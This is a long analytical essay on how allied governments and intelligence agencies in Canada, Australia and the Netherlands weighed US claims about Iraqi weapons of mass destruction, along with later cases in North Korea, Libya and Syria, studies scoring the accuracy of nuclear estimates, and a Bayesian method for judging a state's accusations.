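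Barnes is judging the work of his own former division. The government has released only heavily censored copies of the assessments, so he had to reconstruct many of their judgments from participants' memories. The general direction of the Canadian view is fairly certain, but its exact wording and the analysts' degree of confidence are not. The analysts made at least one mistake in Iraq's favour, when they judged that its missile tests were essentially within UN limits.

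### Australia's two agencies

Australia offers a cleaner comparison, because two agencies served the same government and saw the same intelligence. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) wrote for the prime minister and other ministers, while the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) was part of the defence department. *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003), a report by the Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, compared the two agencies' assessments.

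Australia's Office of National Assessments (ONA) and Defence Intelligence Organisation largely agreed until September 2002. In July they jointly described the evidence of uranium enrichment as "patchy and inconclusive" and noted that US agencies disagreed about the aluminium tubes. On 12 September ONA wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological production. The next day it wrote that Iraq was "highly likely" to have chemical and biological weapons, and it mentioned the tubes without saying that US agencies disagreed about them.

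The second document was an unclassified compilation that the foreign affairs department had requested as a basis for ministers' speeches. DIO told the inquiry that the contributing agencies had never formally cleared the final text. ONA said the change was made because the compilation was for public use, but the committee did not find this convincing. The British dossier could not explain the change either, since ONA said it first saw the dossier almost a week later. The committee suspected that ONA had responded, at least unconsciously, to "policy running strong", a phrase from a former head of the defence department.

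ONA briefly became cautious again on 20 September, when it found no "killer fact" in the British dossier. Its language then hardened, and by 31 January 2003 it was arguing from Iraq's secrecy that Saddam "must have WMD". A week later it wrote that Powell's speech to the Security Council confirmed this, because nothing else could explain the concealment.

DIO stayed closer to what it could establish. In December it reported no known biological weapons production since 1991 and stated that Iraq did not have nuclear weapons. On 10 March it said that trailers or rail cars containing production equipment, together with evidence of a biological agent, would confirm that the mobile laboratories existed, but nobody had found either.

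The law does not explain the difference, because ONA had a statutory guarantee that nobody could dictate its conclusions and DIO had none. Knowing about the quarrels in Washington may have helped DIO, which had four liaison officers there to ONA's one, but ONA also knew about the dispute over the tubes and stopped mentioning it. The agencies' work and staffing may matter more. ONA checked the prime minister's speeches for accuracy and had three analysts in the sections covering Iraq, none working on it full time. DIO had 49 people analysing weapons and defence systems, and its assessments guided troops who might have to face those weapons.

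DIO's record complicates Barnes's explanation. Working for a government that does not need a particular answer probably helps analysts, but DIO remained sceptical while its government was preparing to join the war. Both agencies' directors denied any pressure, and the committee found no evidence of it, so freedom from overt pressure cannot explain why only one agency hardened its line.

DIO still wrongly judged that Iraq probably retained a limited stock of chemical weapons and several biological agents. It submitted extracts from only 14 of more than 189 assessments to the inquiry, so its record may look better than it was.

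### The Netherlands

The Dutch inquiry, the Commissie Irak, examined ministers as much as analysts. Chaired by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Supreme Court, it reported in January 2010 on why the government had supported the invasion. The general intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military counterpart, the MIVD, had little information of their own about Iraq's weapons and relied on foreign services and UN inspectors' reports.

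The MIVD had studied Iraqi weapons since the 1980s and used that knowledge to test its allies' claims. It accepted that Iraq might still have a few hundred tons of chemical agents, but doubted that Iraq could use them effectively after so long. It called the British dossier superficial and the 45-minute claim "very suggestive", since the claim could only refer to battlefield weapons of limited use. The AIVD was less consistent. It criticised a CIA report for offering too little support for its claim about mobile laboratories, then accepted the British dossier, which it could not check, because it trusted the British service.

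On 15 October 2002 the MIVD's director, Joop van Reijn, told a meeting of ministers that the American and British information was "politicised". He later recalled that the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, was unhappy to hear this. Officials summarised him as saying that Iraq had chemical weapons and perhaps biological ones. Van Reijn wrote on the cover of the minutes that they left out much of his nuance, though he could accept the broad outline.

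On 25 September the British embassy had also delivered two secret reports for Balkenende alone, to be returned after reading. His intelligence coordinator assured him that the British could be trusted to have good grounds for their conclusions. The commission found no sign that the coordinator had asked either Dutch service to test the foreign reports he passed on. The secrecy kept the British reports from the people best able to find their weaknesses.

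The commission concluded that ministers had picked statements that fitted the position they already held. The defence minister told parliament that the services' reports were consistent with ministers' public statements. Davids said that officials had handed out intelligence "selectively", according to The Irish Times' *Dutch backed an 'illegal' Iraq invasion, inquiry finds*. According to DutchNews' *Cabinet admits Iraq war mistakes* (2010), the cabinet conceded in February 2010 that it could have told members of parliament more about the services' doubts.

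By then the MIVD's own lapse had also come to light. After Powell's speech in February 2003, it declared that his case rested on "hard facts" and that nobody had manipulated the material. It did not question his reference to powdered anthrax, although Iraq had only ever made the liquid form. Van Reijn had left on 1 January, and Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* points out that his successor had led the Dutch liaison team at the US military command for the Middle East. That may have influenced the service's judgment, but the commission also thought it was simply impressed by Powell's material. The new director later admitted that the service had lacked good grounds for such a firm statement. The AIVD, usually the more alarmed of the two services, did better on the tubes, citing the IAEA in late February to reject Powell's claim about them.

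### What the inspectors found

The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441, which gave the country a "final opportunity" to disarm. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear inspections. UNMOVIC made 731 unannounced inspections of 411 sites, according to *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, a chapter in the report of an Australian parliamentary inquiry. At the peak, the two organisations together had about 115 inspectors in Iraq.

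Both sides could quote Blix's reports. On 27 January he told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and Washington treated this as independent support for its case. On 14 February he said that inspectors were getting into sites without problems and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq still had not accounted for some old material, but he warned against jumping to the conclusion that it existed. On 7 March he reported that inspectors searching for mobile laboratories had seen food-testing vehicles, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity.

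ElBaradei was more definite. In January he reported that the tubes intercepted abroad had the same dimensions as those Iraq was fitting into rockets. Experts from US national laboratories, working temporarily with the inspectors, had seen the rocket production lines at a factory north of Baghdad. On 7 March he added that Iraq would have had practical difficulty making centrifuges from the tubes. He also reported no sign of nuclear work in the new or rebuilt buildings identified in satellite images. The Niger documents had been exposed as forgeries, and he reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. After months of inspections, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

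The nuclear findings deserved more weight than the chemical and biological ones. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes large amounts of equipment and a place to run it, so inspectors who visit the likely sites and find nothing have good evidence that no enrichment is under way. Small stocks of chemical or biological agents are much easier to hide. By early March the inspectors had therefore largely answered the nuclear accusation, which was the most alarming, but not the others.

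Intelligence agencies made surprisingly little use of the inspectors' findings. On 11 March ONA wrote that Iraq claimed to have no banned weapons but that "US and UNMOVIC assessments say the opposite". UNMOVIC had said only that questions remained. ONA had already argued in January that inspectors could not find all of Saddam's weapons "even if given years", so their failure to find weapons could not have changed its mind. The AIVD grew more doubtful of Blix's reports as they became more favourable to Iraq. Even DIO referred to UNMOVIC only once in the extracts that the Australian committee saw. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, blames governments for choosing to listen to flawed intelligence when the inspectors were supplying better information.

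Older inspection records also contained a useful lead from Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. He defected in 1995 and said that no weapons were left. Both Australian agencies knew of his account. The parliamentary committee thought that, given what analysts knew before the war, it was perfectly plausible that bombing, sanctions and inspections had worked, but it saw few assessments that considered this possibility.

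### The undecided members of the Security Council

In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted a second Security Council resolution to clear the way for force. It needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Spain and Bulgaria supported them, but six elected members were undecided: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

Chile and Mexico came under heavy American pressure. Their presidents, Ricardo Lagos and Vicente Fox, spoke regularly with Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and told him they would not join the coalition if Canada also refused. Canada did not have a seat on the Security Council, but its ambassador, Paul Heinbecker, proposed a compromise there on 19 February. Under it, Blix would list the most important disarmament tasks in order of urgency, and Iraq would have to complete them by a deadline. Chrétien hoped to gain six to eight weeks, but by 11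 March Heinbecker was offering three.

Under such a plan, the undecided members could have watched how Iraq performed on specific tasks before voting, rather than ruling immediately on whether it had weapons. Chile put forward a similar proposal, but the White House dismissed both as a "non-starter". France also would not support a text that might lead to force. The sponsors of the second resolution withdrew it when they could not find the votes. Sayle also reports that American "hardball" led to the removal of the Mexican and Chilean ambassadors to the UN.

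The refusal to wait even three weeks suggested that Washington's timetable no longer depended on the inspectors. Bill Graham, Canada's foreign minister, had suspected this since at least 30 January, when he told Powell that it sounded as if the Americans had made up their minds. Powell did not reply. These events gave other governments a reason to stop treating American urgency as a sign of new evidence, though they did not show whether Iraq had weapons.

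Some analysts had separated the two questions months earlier. A memorandum to Chrétien on 14 August 2002 called US action against Iraq "a question of when, not if". DIO also judged that the United States was committed to military action regardless of the intelligence.

### What separated good judgment from bad

The most useful contrasts are within a single country. Australia's DIO and ONA drew different conclusions from the same reports, and the Dutch MIVD abandoned its scepticism within a few months, although it could verify little in Powell's speech. In both countries, the better assessments came from people who compared each claim with what they already knew about the weapons and who could disagree with an ally or a minister. This freedom did not guarantee influence. Van Reijn told the prime minister directly that the evidence was politicised, but the official summary omitted this.

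Agreement between governments was weaker evidence than it appeared. Several allied intelligence services received Curveball's story, and each could repeat it sincerely without adding new evidence. About 97 percent of Australia's intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies. The number of reports rose tenfold from September 2002, but in the months before the war only 22 percent came from sources with a good record, and the Australian parliamentary committee reviewing the intelligence could not tell how many separate sources there were. Australia's Office of National Assessments (ONA) nevertheless drew confidence from the "accumulation of intelligence".

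Van Reijn thought the Americans had the same soft data as the Dutch. His service repeatedly asked them and the British for more about their sources, and got no answer. Andrew Wilkie, who left Australia's Office of National Assessments shortly before the war, said raw reports seldom arrived with adequate notes on their sources. A small service may never learn an informant's name, but it can ask whether two reports come from the same person. If its ally will not say, it should not count the second report as confirmation.

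Investigators already knew which answer was right when they looked for good analysis, and an intelligence service that doubted every accusation would also have looked wise about Iraq. The sample is only three countries, all close American allies, and the evidence is incomplete even for them. For example, the United States and Britain refused to release to the Dutch commission the reports they had shared with the Netherlands.

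A government's position on the war is also a poor guide to how well it judged the weapons. Germany opposed the invasion, although its intelligence service had passed on Curveball's reports. Michael Heazle, a scholar of international relations, argues that Iraq was a failure of policy and that blaming intelligence is the worst lesson to draw. He contrasts this view with that of officials who found it convenient to blame intelligence. The Dutch evidence gives him some support, since the AIVD's former head told the commission that the agency's findings had no impact on the decision.

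Canada had several reasons to stay out of the war besides its analysts' doubts. Chrétien objected to overthrowing foreign governments and told Bush in September 2002 that Canada would need the Security Council's approval. Nearly all of his party's MPs opposed a war without UN support, and only 10 percent of Canadians favoured one in a poll taken around the start of February. Eddie Goldenberg, one of Chrétien's closest advisers, recalled that intelligence was not a factor. Chrétien did say publicly that the reports he saw failed to support the American claims, so they may have strengthened a view he already held. But if the Council had approved an invasion, Canada might have found it very hard to stay out, even though its own analysts doubted that the weapons existed.

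## Accusations that proved correct and the overall record

The American agencies that misjudged Iraq in 2002 were mostly right in what they reported that year about North Korea and Libya. A foreign ministry that judged American claims only by the Iraq case would have rejected some true ones. It would also have overlooked the risk that these agencies miss ongoing weapons work, as they have several times.

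### North Korea's centrifuges

In October 2002, James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen the reactor that could supply it with plutonium, the other main bomb material, so enrichment would have given it another way to make a weapon. A month later, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that might, by the middle of the decade, make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year.

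The evidence was mostly about purchases. Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s, and North Korea had been trying to buy materials for many more machines. Joseph DeTrani, the senior US intelligence official on North Korea, later testified that the memoir of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, described a transfer of "a few dozen centrifuges" (testimony reproduced in One Free Korea's *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea's Uranium Program*). That was enough to copy but far too few to make a bomb, and Washington did not know how far the copying had gone.

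The accusation had large consequences anyway. Negotiations collapsed, and over the next four years North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a plutonium bomb, according to the American public radio station KPBS (2007).

Then the American position seemed to soften. DeTrani told a Senate hearing in February 2007 that the agencies had "high confidence" that North Korea had been buying what it needed for a production-scale programme, but only "mid-confidence" that the programme itself existed. According to the Arms Control Association, Christopher Hill, the chief US negotiator, said that North Korea had bought parts but that Washington did not know how "far they got". In November the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that US intelligence officials did not know where the programme was based.

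Many people heard this as a retraction. Senator Jack Reed, who had questioned DeTrani, said the administration's decision appeared to have led to a fourfold increase in North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*. He wondered whether officials had confused the country's ambitions with its accomplishments. Newspapers drew comparisons with Iraq, although Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) pointed out that reporters had already described the doubts in 2003 and 2005. DeTrani tried to correct the impression within days. In a statement quoted in SpaceWar's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*, he said all the agencies had "at least moderate confidence" that North Korea was still trying to acquire enrichment. In 2010 the political scientist Alexander Montgomery still considered the accusation dubious, according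 to *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile of his research.

North Korea itself settled the matter on 12 November 2010, when it showed three visitors from Stanford University around its Yongbyon nuclear complex. One was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His report, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010), described a modern enrichment plant at the site where North Korea made reactor fuel. He had long believed that the country was enriching uranium but had expected "a few small cascades", or linked groups of centrifuges, according to the Deccan Herald. He saw about 2,000 centrifuges and a control room far more modern than anything else at Yongbyon. He estimated that the plant could make two tons of reactor-grade uranium a year, or up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one or two bombs. He could not confirm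 that it was running, though the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* quotes him as finding North Korea's claim "not inconsistent" with what he saw.

It took eight years to confirm that the central accusation was true. The CIA's forecast of mid-decade production is harder to judge. The hall that Hecker saw was new and was in a building previously used to make fuel rods, so it was not the plant the CIA had described in 2002. But engineers rarely install 2,000 centrifuges without having run some elsewhere first. *Testimony of Amb. Joseph R. DeTrani* (2013) refers to other enrichment sites that North Korea had not disclosed. The 2002 forecast may have been years too early, or roughly right about a plant that no outsider has visited.

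In hindsight, the 2007 wording was sound. The agencies had good evidence of purchases and weaker evidence of a working programme, and they gave the two judgments different confidence levels. But readers who had just learned to distrust American certainty about Iraq took this admission of uncertainty as evidence that the programme did not exist.

### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, privately sold the same technology. His network offered centrifuges, bomb designs and introductions to suppliers. American and British intelligence officers penetrated it and watched it for years without disclosing what they knew. Washington did not publicly accuse Libya, one of his customers, as it did North Korea.

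By 2000 they had learned that centrifuge technology was on its way to Libya, and they later established that the network had also supplied a design for a nuclear weapon. In October 2003 the German-owned freighter *BBC China*, bound for Libya with centrifuge parts, diverted to an Italian port at the request of the American and British governments, and officials there removed the parts. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and inspectors arrived in January. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Public proof came only about four years after the first intelligence of shipments to Libya.

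Some of the doubters were the American analysts themselves. Until 1999 they had regarded Libya as too incompetent to build such weapons, because it had little high-technology industry and few trained scientists. The Silberman-Robb commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) calls the agencies' work on Libya mostly a success and credits the seizure of the ship with a critical part in Libya's decision to disclose its programmes. But Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, so the seizure probably hastened a decision that Muammar Gaddafi was already considering.

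Inspectors could then compare the estimates with what was in Libyan warehouses. The agencies had been right about the centrifuges, the uranium gas to feed them, and Libya's 1978 purchase of uranium concentrate from Niger. Forged documents later described a similar purchase by Iraq. Analysts had estimated that Libya had up to about 100 metric tons of mustard agent, but it declared about 24. They had expected about 1,000 bombs, and it declared more than 3,500 empty chemical munitions.

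The errors about capability were larger. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Libya could make enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007. That date was unrealistic, because Libya had bought equipment it could not yet operate. The commission noted that analysts sometimes equated buying with being able to build. Analysts had also suspected a small biological weapons programme, but inspectors never confirmed it, and the suspect buildings they visited all had legitimate civilian uses.

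### The reactor in the Syrian desert

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The US government said almost nothing about the strike until 24 April 2008, when intelligence officials briefed Congress and reporters and showed photographs taken inside the building before the attack. They said the building had held a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and closely resembling the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

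The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found the plant that Syria would need to extract plutonium from used fuel. They still believed the reactor was meant for weapons, since it was poorly suited to generating electricity and had no visible power lines. The distinction affected the decision of President Bush, who had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site and later wrote that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies were prepared to call it a weapons programme.

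Syria said the building was an ordinary military one. ElBaradei, still head of the IAEA, complained that the United States had withheld its information until after the bombing, so inspectors never had the chance to examine the building. By the time they visited, in June 2008, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused further visits.

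In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred Syria to the Security Council the next month, against the votes of Russia and China. In 2024 inspectors sampled three other places that they suspected of links to al-Kibar. The agency reported in September 2025 that they had found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium at one of them. A reactor of this kind would use natural uranium as fuel, so the result supports the original claim, but it does little to show what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

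American officials did not always mention the doubt about the building's purpose. In his 2013 testimony, DeTrani called it "a nuclear weapons plutonium facility". A diplomat new to the case would not have learned from that description that the agencies had once had low confidence that the building was meant for weapons.

The agencies correctly judged that secret nuclear work existed in North Korea, Libya and Syria, but they were much less reliable about its scale, timing or purpose. They did worst at judging how soon a weapon could be ready, which is usually what governments care about most when deciding between sanctions, inspections and force.

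### Programmes that the agencies missed

One of the clearest underestimates also concerned Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb but had little idea how much he had built. American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few analysts had thought to look for it. The IAEA's inspectors had also missed the programme.

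Advocates also use such failures to argue for policies. *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, from the Heritage Foundation, which favoured missile defence, cited the earlier intelligence failure in Iraq as a reason to distrust a reassuring estimate about long-range missiles. That failure probably also made American analysts more willing to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002.

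India surprised US intelligence agencies in May 1998 with five nuclear tests in three days. American satellites had spotted preparations for a test in 1995, and the US ambassador had shown Indian officials the evidence, which helped persuade them to call it off. The officials also learned from it what the satellites could see. In 1998 the Indian team worked largely at night and concealed its equipment. The governing party had promised in its election manifesto to acquire nuclear weapons, but American analysts did not expect it to act so quickly.

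The tendency to predict weapons advances too late goes back to the start of the nuclear age. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that US agencies had put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at 1953, and that Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported that American forces in Afghanistan found in 2001 that al-Qaeda's biological weapons research was further along than analysts had believed.

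Policy can lead governments to understate threats as well as exaggerate them. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and American law put Pakistan's aid at risk if it was building a nuclear bomb. Richard Barlow, a US government analyst, lost his job at the Defense Department after telling his managers that he believed testimony to Congress about Pakistan's nuclear programme was false. A state that checks other governments' claims only for exaggeration would miss this kind of distortion, which appears mainly as silence about a friendly country.

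### Three counts of nuclear estimates

Individual cases cannot show how often intelligence agencies are right. Friedman (2014) found that US agencies had never systematically scored the accuracy of their estimates, and that official reviews concentrated on conspicuous failures.

Scholars who have tried to fill the gap for nuclear weapons have reached surprisingly different answers. *Misunderestimation* (2006) is an early version of a study that Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014. Miller (2021) used declassified US estimates from the Cold War. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, summarised several years of work in American, British and German archives.

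| Count | What it scores | Result | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misunderestimation* and Montgomery's later figures | US estimates of 16 countries' nuclear programmes, 1940s to 1990s | 9 of 16 too high | Overestimation |
| Miller | 199 US judgments about whether countries sought the bomb, 1957–1966 | Nearly 80 percent right | False alarms in the 1950s, few afterwards |
| Good Authority | Estimates of how close countries were to a weapon, mostly Cold War | US and British estimates right well over 90 percent of the time | Underestimation, ten to one since the 1960s |

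Montgomery and Mount treat each country's programme as one case and ask whether American estimates overstated or understated it. They attribute most of the errors to policy. Montgomery points out, for instance, that warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations with Washington worsened. The observation is fair, but it does not show that policy caused the change in the warnings, since relations may also have worsened because of new intelligence about enrichment.

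Two of the nine overestimates in Montgomery's 2010 count also show how much the result depends on who does the scoring. One is Libya, which the Silberman-Robb commission called a success. Both verdicts are defensible, because the agencies were right about the equipment and wrong about the date. The other is North Korea, which Montgomery classified before Hecker saw the centrifuge hall. Removing North Korea alone would leave eight overestimates in sixteen.

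Miller scored individual judgments instead of whole programmes. He counted a judgment as correct if the analysts thought an outcome more likely than not and it happened within the period they specified, normally ten years, or if they thought it unlikely and it did not happen. His yearly figures, published in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, show that accuracy rose sharply, from 21 correct judgments out of 43 in 1957–58 to 135 out of 156 in 1960–66.

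Most countries never try to build a bomb, so those percentages should be compared with the results of answering "no" every time. By the appendix's numbers, that answer would have been right in 58 percent of the earlier cases and 64 percent of the later ones. The analysts of the 1950s did worse than that. They repeatedly suspected countries such as Canada, Japan, Sweden and West Germany of moving toward a bomb. By the 1960s, analysts were right in 87 percent of cases, clearly better than always answering "no".

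Miller attributes the improvement to the analysts learning from their mistakes, and he tested several other explanations. New spy satellites cannot explain much of the change, because they mostly photographed different countries from those where the estimates improved. Turnover on the board that supervised the estimates cannot explain much either, because the board kept the same share of its 1957 members between 1958 and 1960. Miller left out 54 judgments that were too vague to score, but the analysts had been slightly vaguer in the 1950s, so they did not improve their results by hedging more.

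The main limit of Miller's study is the kind of country it covers. West Germany and Japan account for a fifth of the judgments, and both were American allies with fairly open politics. Judging whether West Germany wanted a bomb in 1963 has little in common with finding a hidden centrifuge hall in North Korea. The estimates also predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although a 1974 estimate that Miller scored separately was about as accurate as those of the 1960s.

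Bollfrass's count is the most favourable to American intelligence. It also covers other countries' services, which makes it useful to governments looking for a second opinion. Continental European estimates were wrong about half the time, so a European ally's assessment may be less accurate than the American one it is supposed to check. Bollfrass found that estimates were better where IAEA inspections were strict, and tended to be worse for nuclear programmes that were large or relied heavily on imports. British and American intelligence watched Khan buy parts abroad at the start of his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

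The percentages depend on judgments about how to score each estimate. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* describes a British example. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised. In 1965 the committee had erred the other way by estimating that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to.

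The three counts contradict each other less than they seem to. Montgomery and Mount look at countries that apparently did pursue weapons, and ask how far along they were. Miller mainly asks what governments wanted. Bollfrass includes many estimates of countries that were nowhere near a bomb, which are easier to get right. In all three counts, the 2002 estimate on Iraq looks unusual for the size of its error. They disagree on whether American agencies generally exaggerate, so a government should be wary of anyone who cites only one of them.

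### How well forecasters know their own limits

A state that receives a threat assessment also needs to know whether events given a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested this on Canadian forecasts written between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts came from the Middle East and Africa division that Alan Barnes had run during the Iraq debate. Its analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their predictions, for example a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would launch a war in the next six months. Experts then recorded what happened in 1,514 cases.

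The Canadian analysts were on the right side of even odds in 94 percent of their forecasts. The study also used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an analyst gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.01; if it does not happen, the score is 0.81. Answering 50 percent every time gives a score of 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074.

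Their main fault was underconfidence. Events to which they gave a 75 percent chance happened closer to 90 percent of the time, and they were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes consider this less harmful than overconfidence, which can lead a government to act on something that may be false.

Barnes was again assessing his own former office. The study excluded forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of those with numbers, and another group that used words such as "might". When the researchers included these as near-guesses, the score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10, so the exclusions do not explain the good result. A bigger reservation is that the forecasts covered Middle Eastern and African affairs in general. Analysts can follow elections and alliances in the open and soon learn whether they were right, but they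 get no such feedback about a hidden laboratory.

National security officials answering quickly do far worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. The officials, most of them attending military colleges, estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones.

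These were quick survey answers, and a formal estimate involves much more work. The result is still relevant to people who read estimates, because a minister or ambassador hearing an American briefing often has to react on the spot. Friedman's sample included many officials of allied governments in roughly that position. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced their overconfidence, which makes it one of the easier precautions for a small foreign ministry to take.

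### Successes and failures that no one can count

Intelligence failures become public more often than successes, usually because a parliament or a newspaper forces the agencies to disclose them. The Khan operation became public only because Libya disarmed and Khan confessed, and even then the Silberman-Robb commission could not describe how the agencies had carried it out. Other correct warnings presumably remain secret because their sources are still useful. The public record therefore makes the agencies look worse than they are, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

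A correct warning can also prevent the thing it warns about. In 1988 a CIA informant at Taiwan's nuclear research institute fled to the United States with evidence of weapons work, and Washington pressed Taiwan into shutting the work down. If an analyst had forecast in 1987 that Taiwan would have a bomb within ten years, the forecast would be a false alarm in a simple count. India's abandoned test in 1995 raises the same problem. Nobody can know when Libya's centrifuges would have produced enough uranium for a bomb, although what inspectors found makes 2007 very unlikely.

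In separate work on civilian nuclear power, Miller argues that states with nuclear energy programmes are more likely to have secret weapons work detected and to come under pressure to stop it. Accusations against these states are therefore more likely to look like false alarms afterwards than accusations against isolated states with little to lose.

Other gaps in the record make the agencies look more accurate than they were. If a government starts weapons work and abandons it without being noticed, scholars will probably count the estimate that it had no programme as correct. Archives release old documents unevenly, and may release the most embarrassing ones last.

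The most serious gap for a receiving state is that all three nuclear counts measure the accuracy of estimates written for the claimant's own government, not of public accusations. Leaders choose which judgments to publicise, and they may choose the best supported or the most useful. In 2002 the Bush administration publicised its claims about Iraq and North Korea within months of each other while still keeping quiet about Libya, where its evidence was strongest.

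## Calculating how far a claim should change a belief

To judge a new accusation, a foreign ministry has to consider both the claimant's past accuracy and how likely the claimant would be to say the same thing if the danger did not exist. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines that likelihood with what the ministry already believed. The rule is simplest in odds, where a 30 percent chance is 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

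**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The old odds come from the prior, which is the probability the ministry assigned to the claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged because the evidence is equally likely either way.

### An accusation from a claimant that sometimes bluffs

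Suppose a powerful state accuses a country of secretly enriching uranium for a bomb. Before hearing this, the ministry thought there was a 30 percent chance of such a programme. It makes three assumptions about the claimant:

- If the programme exists, the claimant believes in it 80 percent of the time.
- If there is no programme, the claimant mistakenly believes in one 20 percent of the time.
- The claimant always makes the accusation when it believes it. When it does not, it makes the accusation half the time anyway, because the restrictions it wants would be useful to it.

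In 100 cases with a real programme, the claimant would make the accusation sincerely in 80 and as a bluff in 10 (half of the other 20), for a total of 90. In 100 cases without one, it would make the accusation sincerely in 20 and as a bluff in 40 (half of the other 80), for a total of 60. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the accusation raises the odds of a real programme from 0.43 to 0.64, and the probability from 30 to 39 percent.

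Nine points is a small change for a grave accusation from a well-informed state. The accusation is weak evidence because the ministry would probably have heard it even if it were false.

Under the same assumptions, silence would be more informative than the accusation. The claimant would stay silent in 10 of every 100 cases with a programme and 40 of every 100 without one, so silence would lower the probability to about 10 percent. But real claimants often stay silent about programmes they believe exist, as Washington did about Libya's centrifuges.

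### Why sincerity is not accuracy

Now suppose the ministry becomes certain that the claimant believes its own accusation. That rules out a bluff, so the ratio becomes 80 to 20, or 4, and the probability rises to 63 percent. Further proof of sincerity cannot raise it, because the remaining doubt is about whether the claimant is honestly mistaken.

A claimant that has convinced itself of a theory can be sincere and still provide weak evidence. If it would believe in a programme 60 percent of the time when none existed, the ratio would be only 80 to 60, and the probability would reach 36 percent. That is lower than the probability the ministry reached with the claimant that sometimes bluffed but was harder to fool.

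The clearest example is the invasion of Iraq, which was good evidence that the administration believed at least the core of its claim. If it had known Iraq had no weapons, it would have expected its soldiers to find none, in front of the world's press. The political scientist David Lake wrote on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, even if officials were also fitting the intelligence to the policy. But their conviction rested partly on Curveball's story, and the invasion didn't make that story more reliable.

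Reluctance to act is equally limited evidence. President Bush's refusal to bomb al-Kibar was good evidence of how unsure his agencies were about the building's purpose, but an outsider who took it as a sign that there was no reactor would have been wrong.

### Adding a search

A search can reveal a claimant's mistakes as well as its bluffs. Suppose inspectors would find a real programme 70 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. If they find nothing, that result had a 30 percent chance if the programme exists and a 95 percent chance if it does not, a ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. The probability that the programme exists falls from 39 to 17 percent. If they had found something, the ratio would have been 0.70/0.05, or 14, and the probability would have risen to 90 percent.

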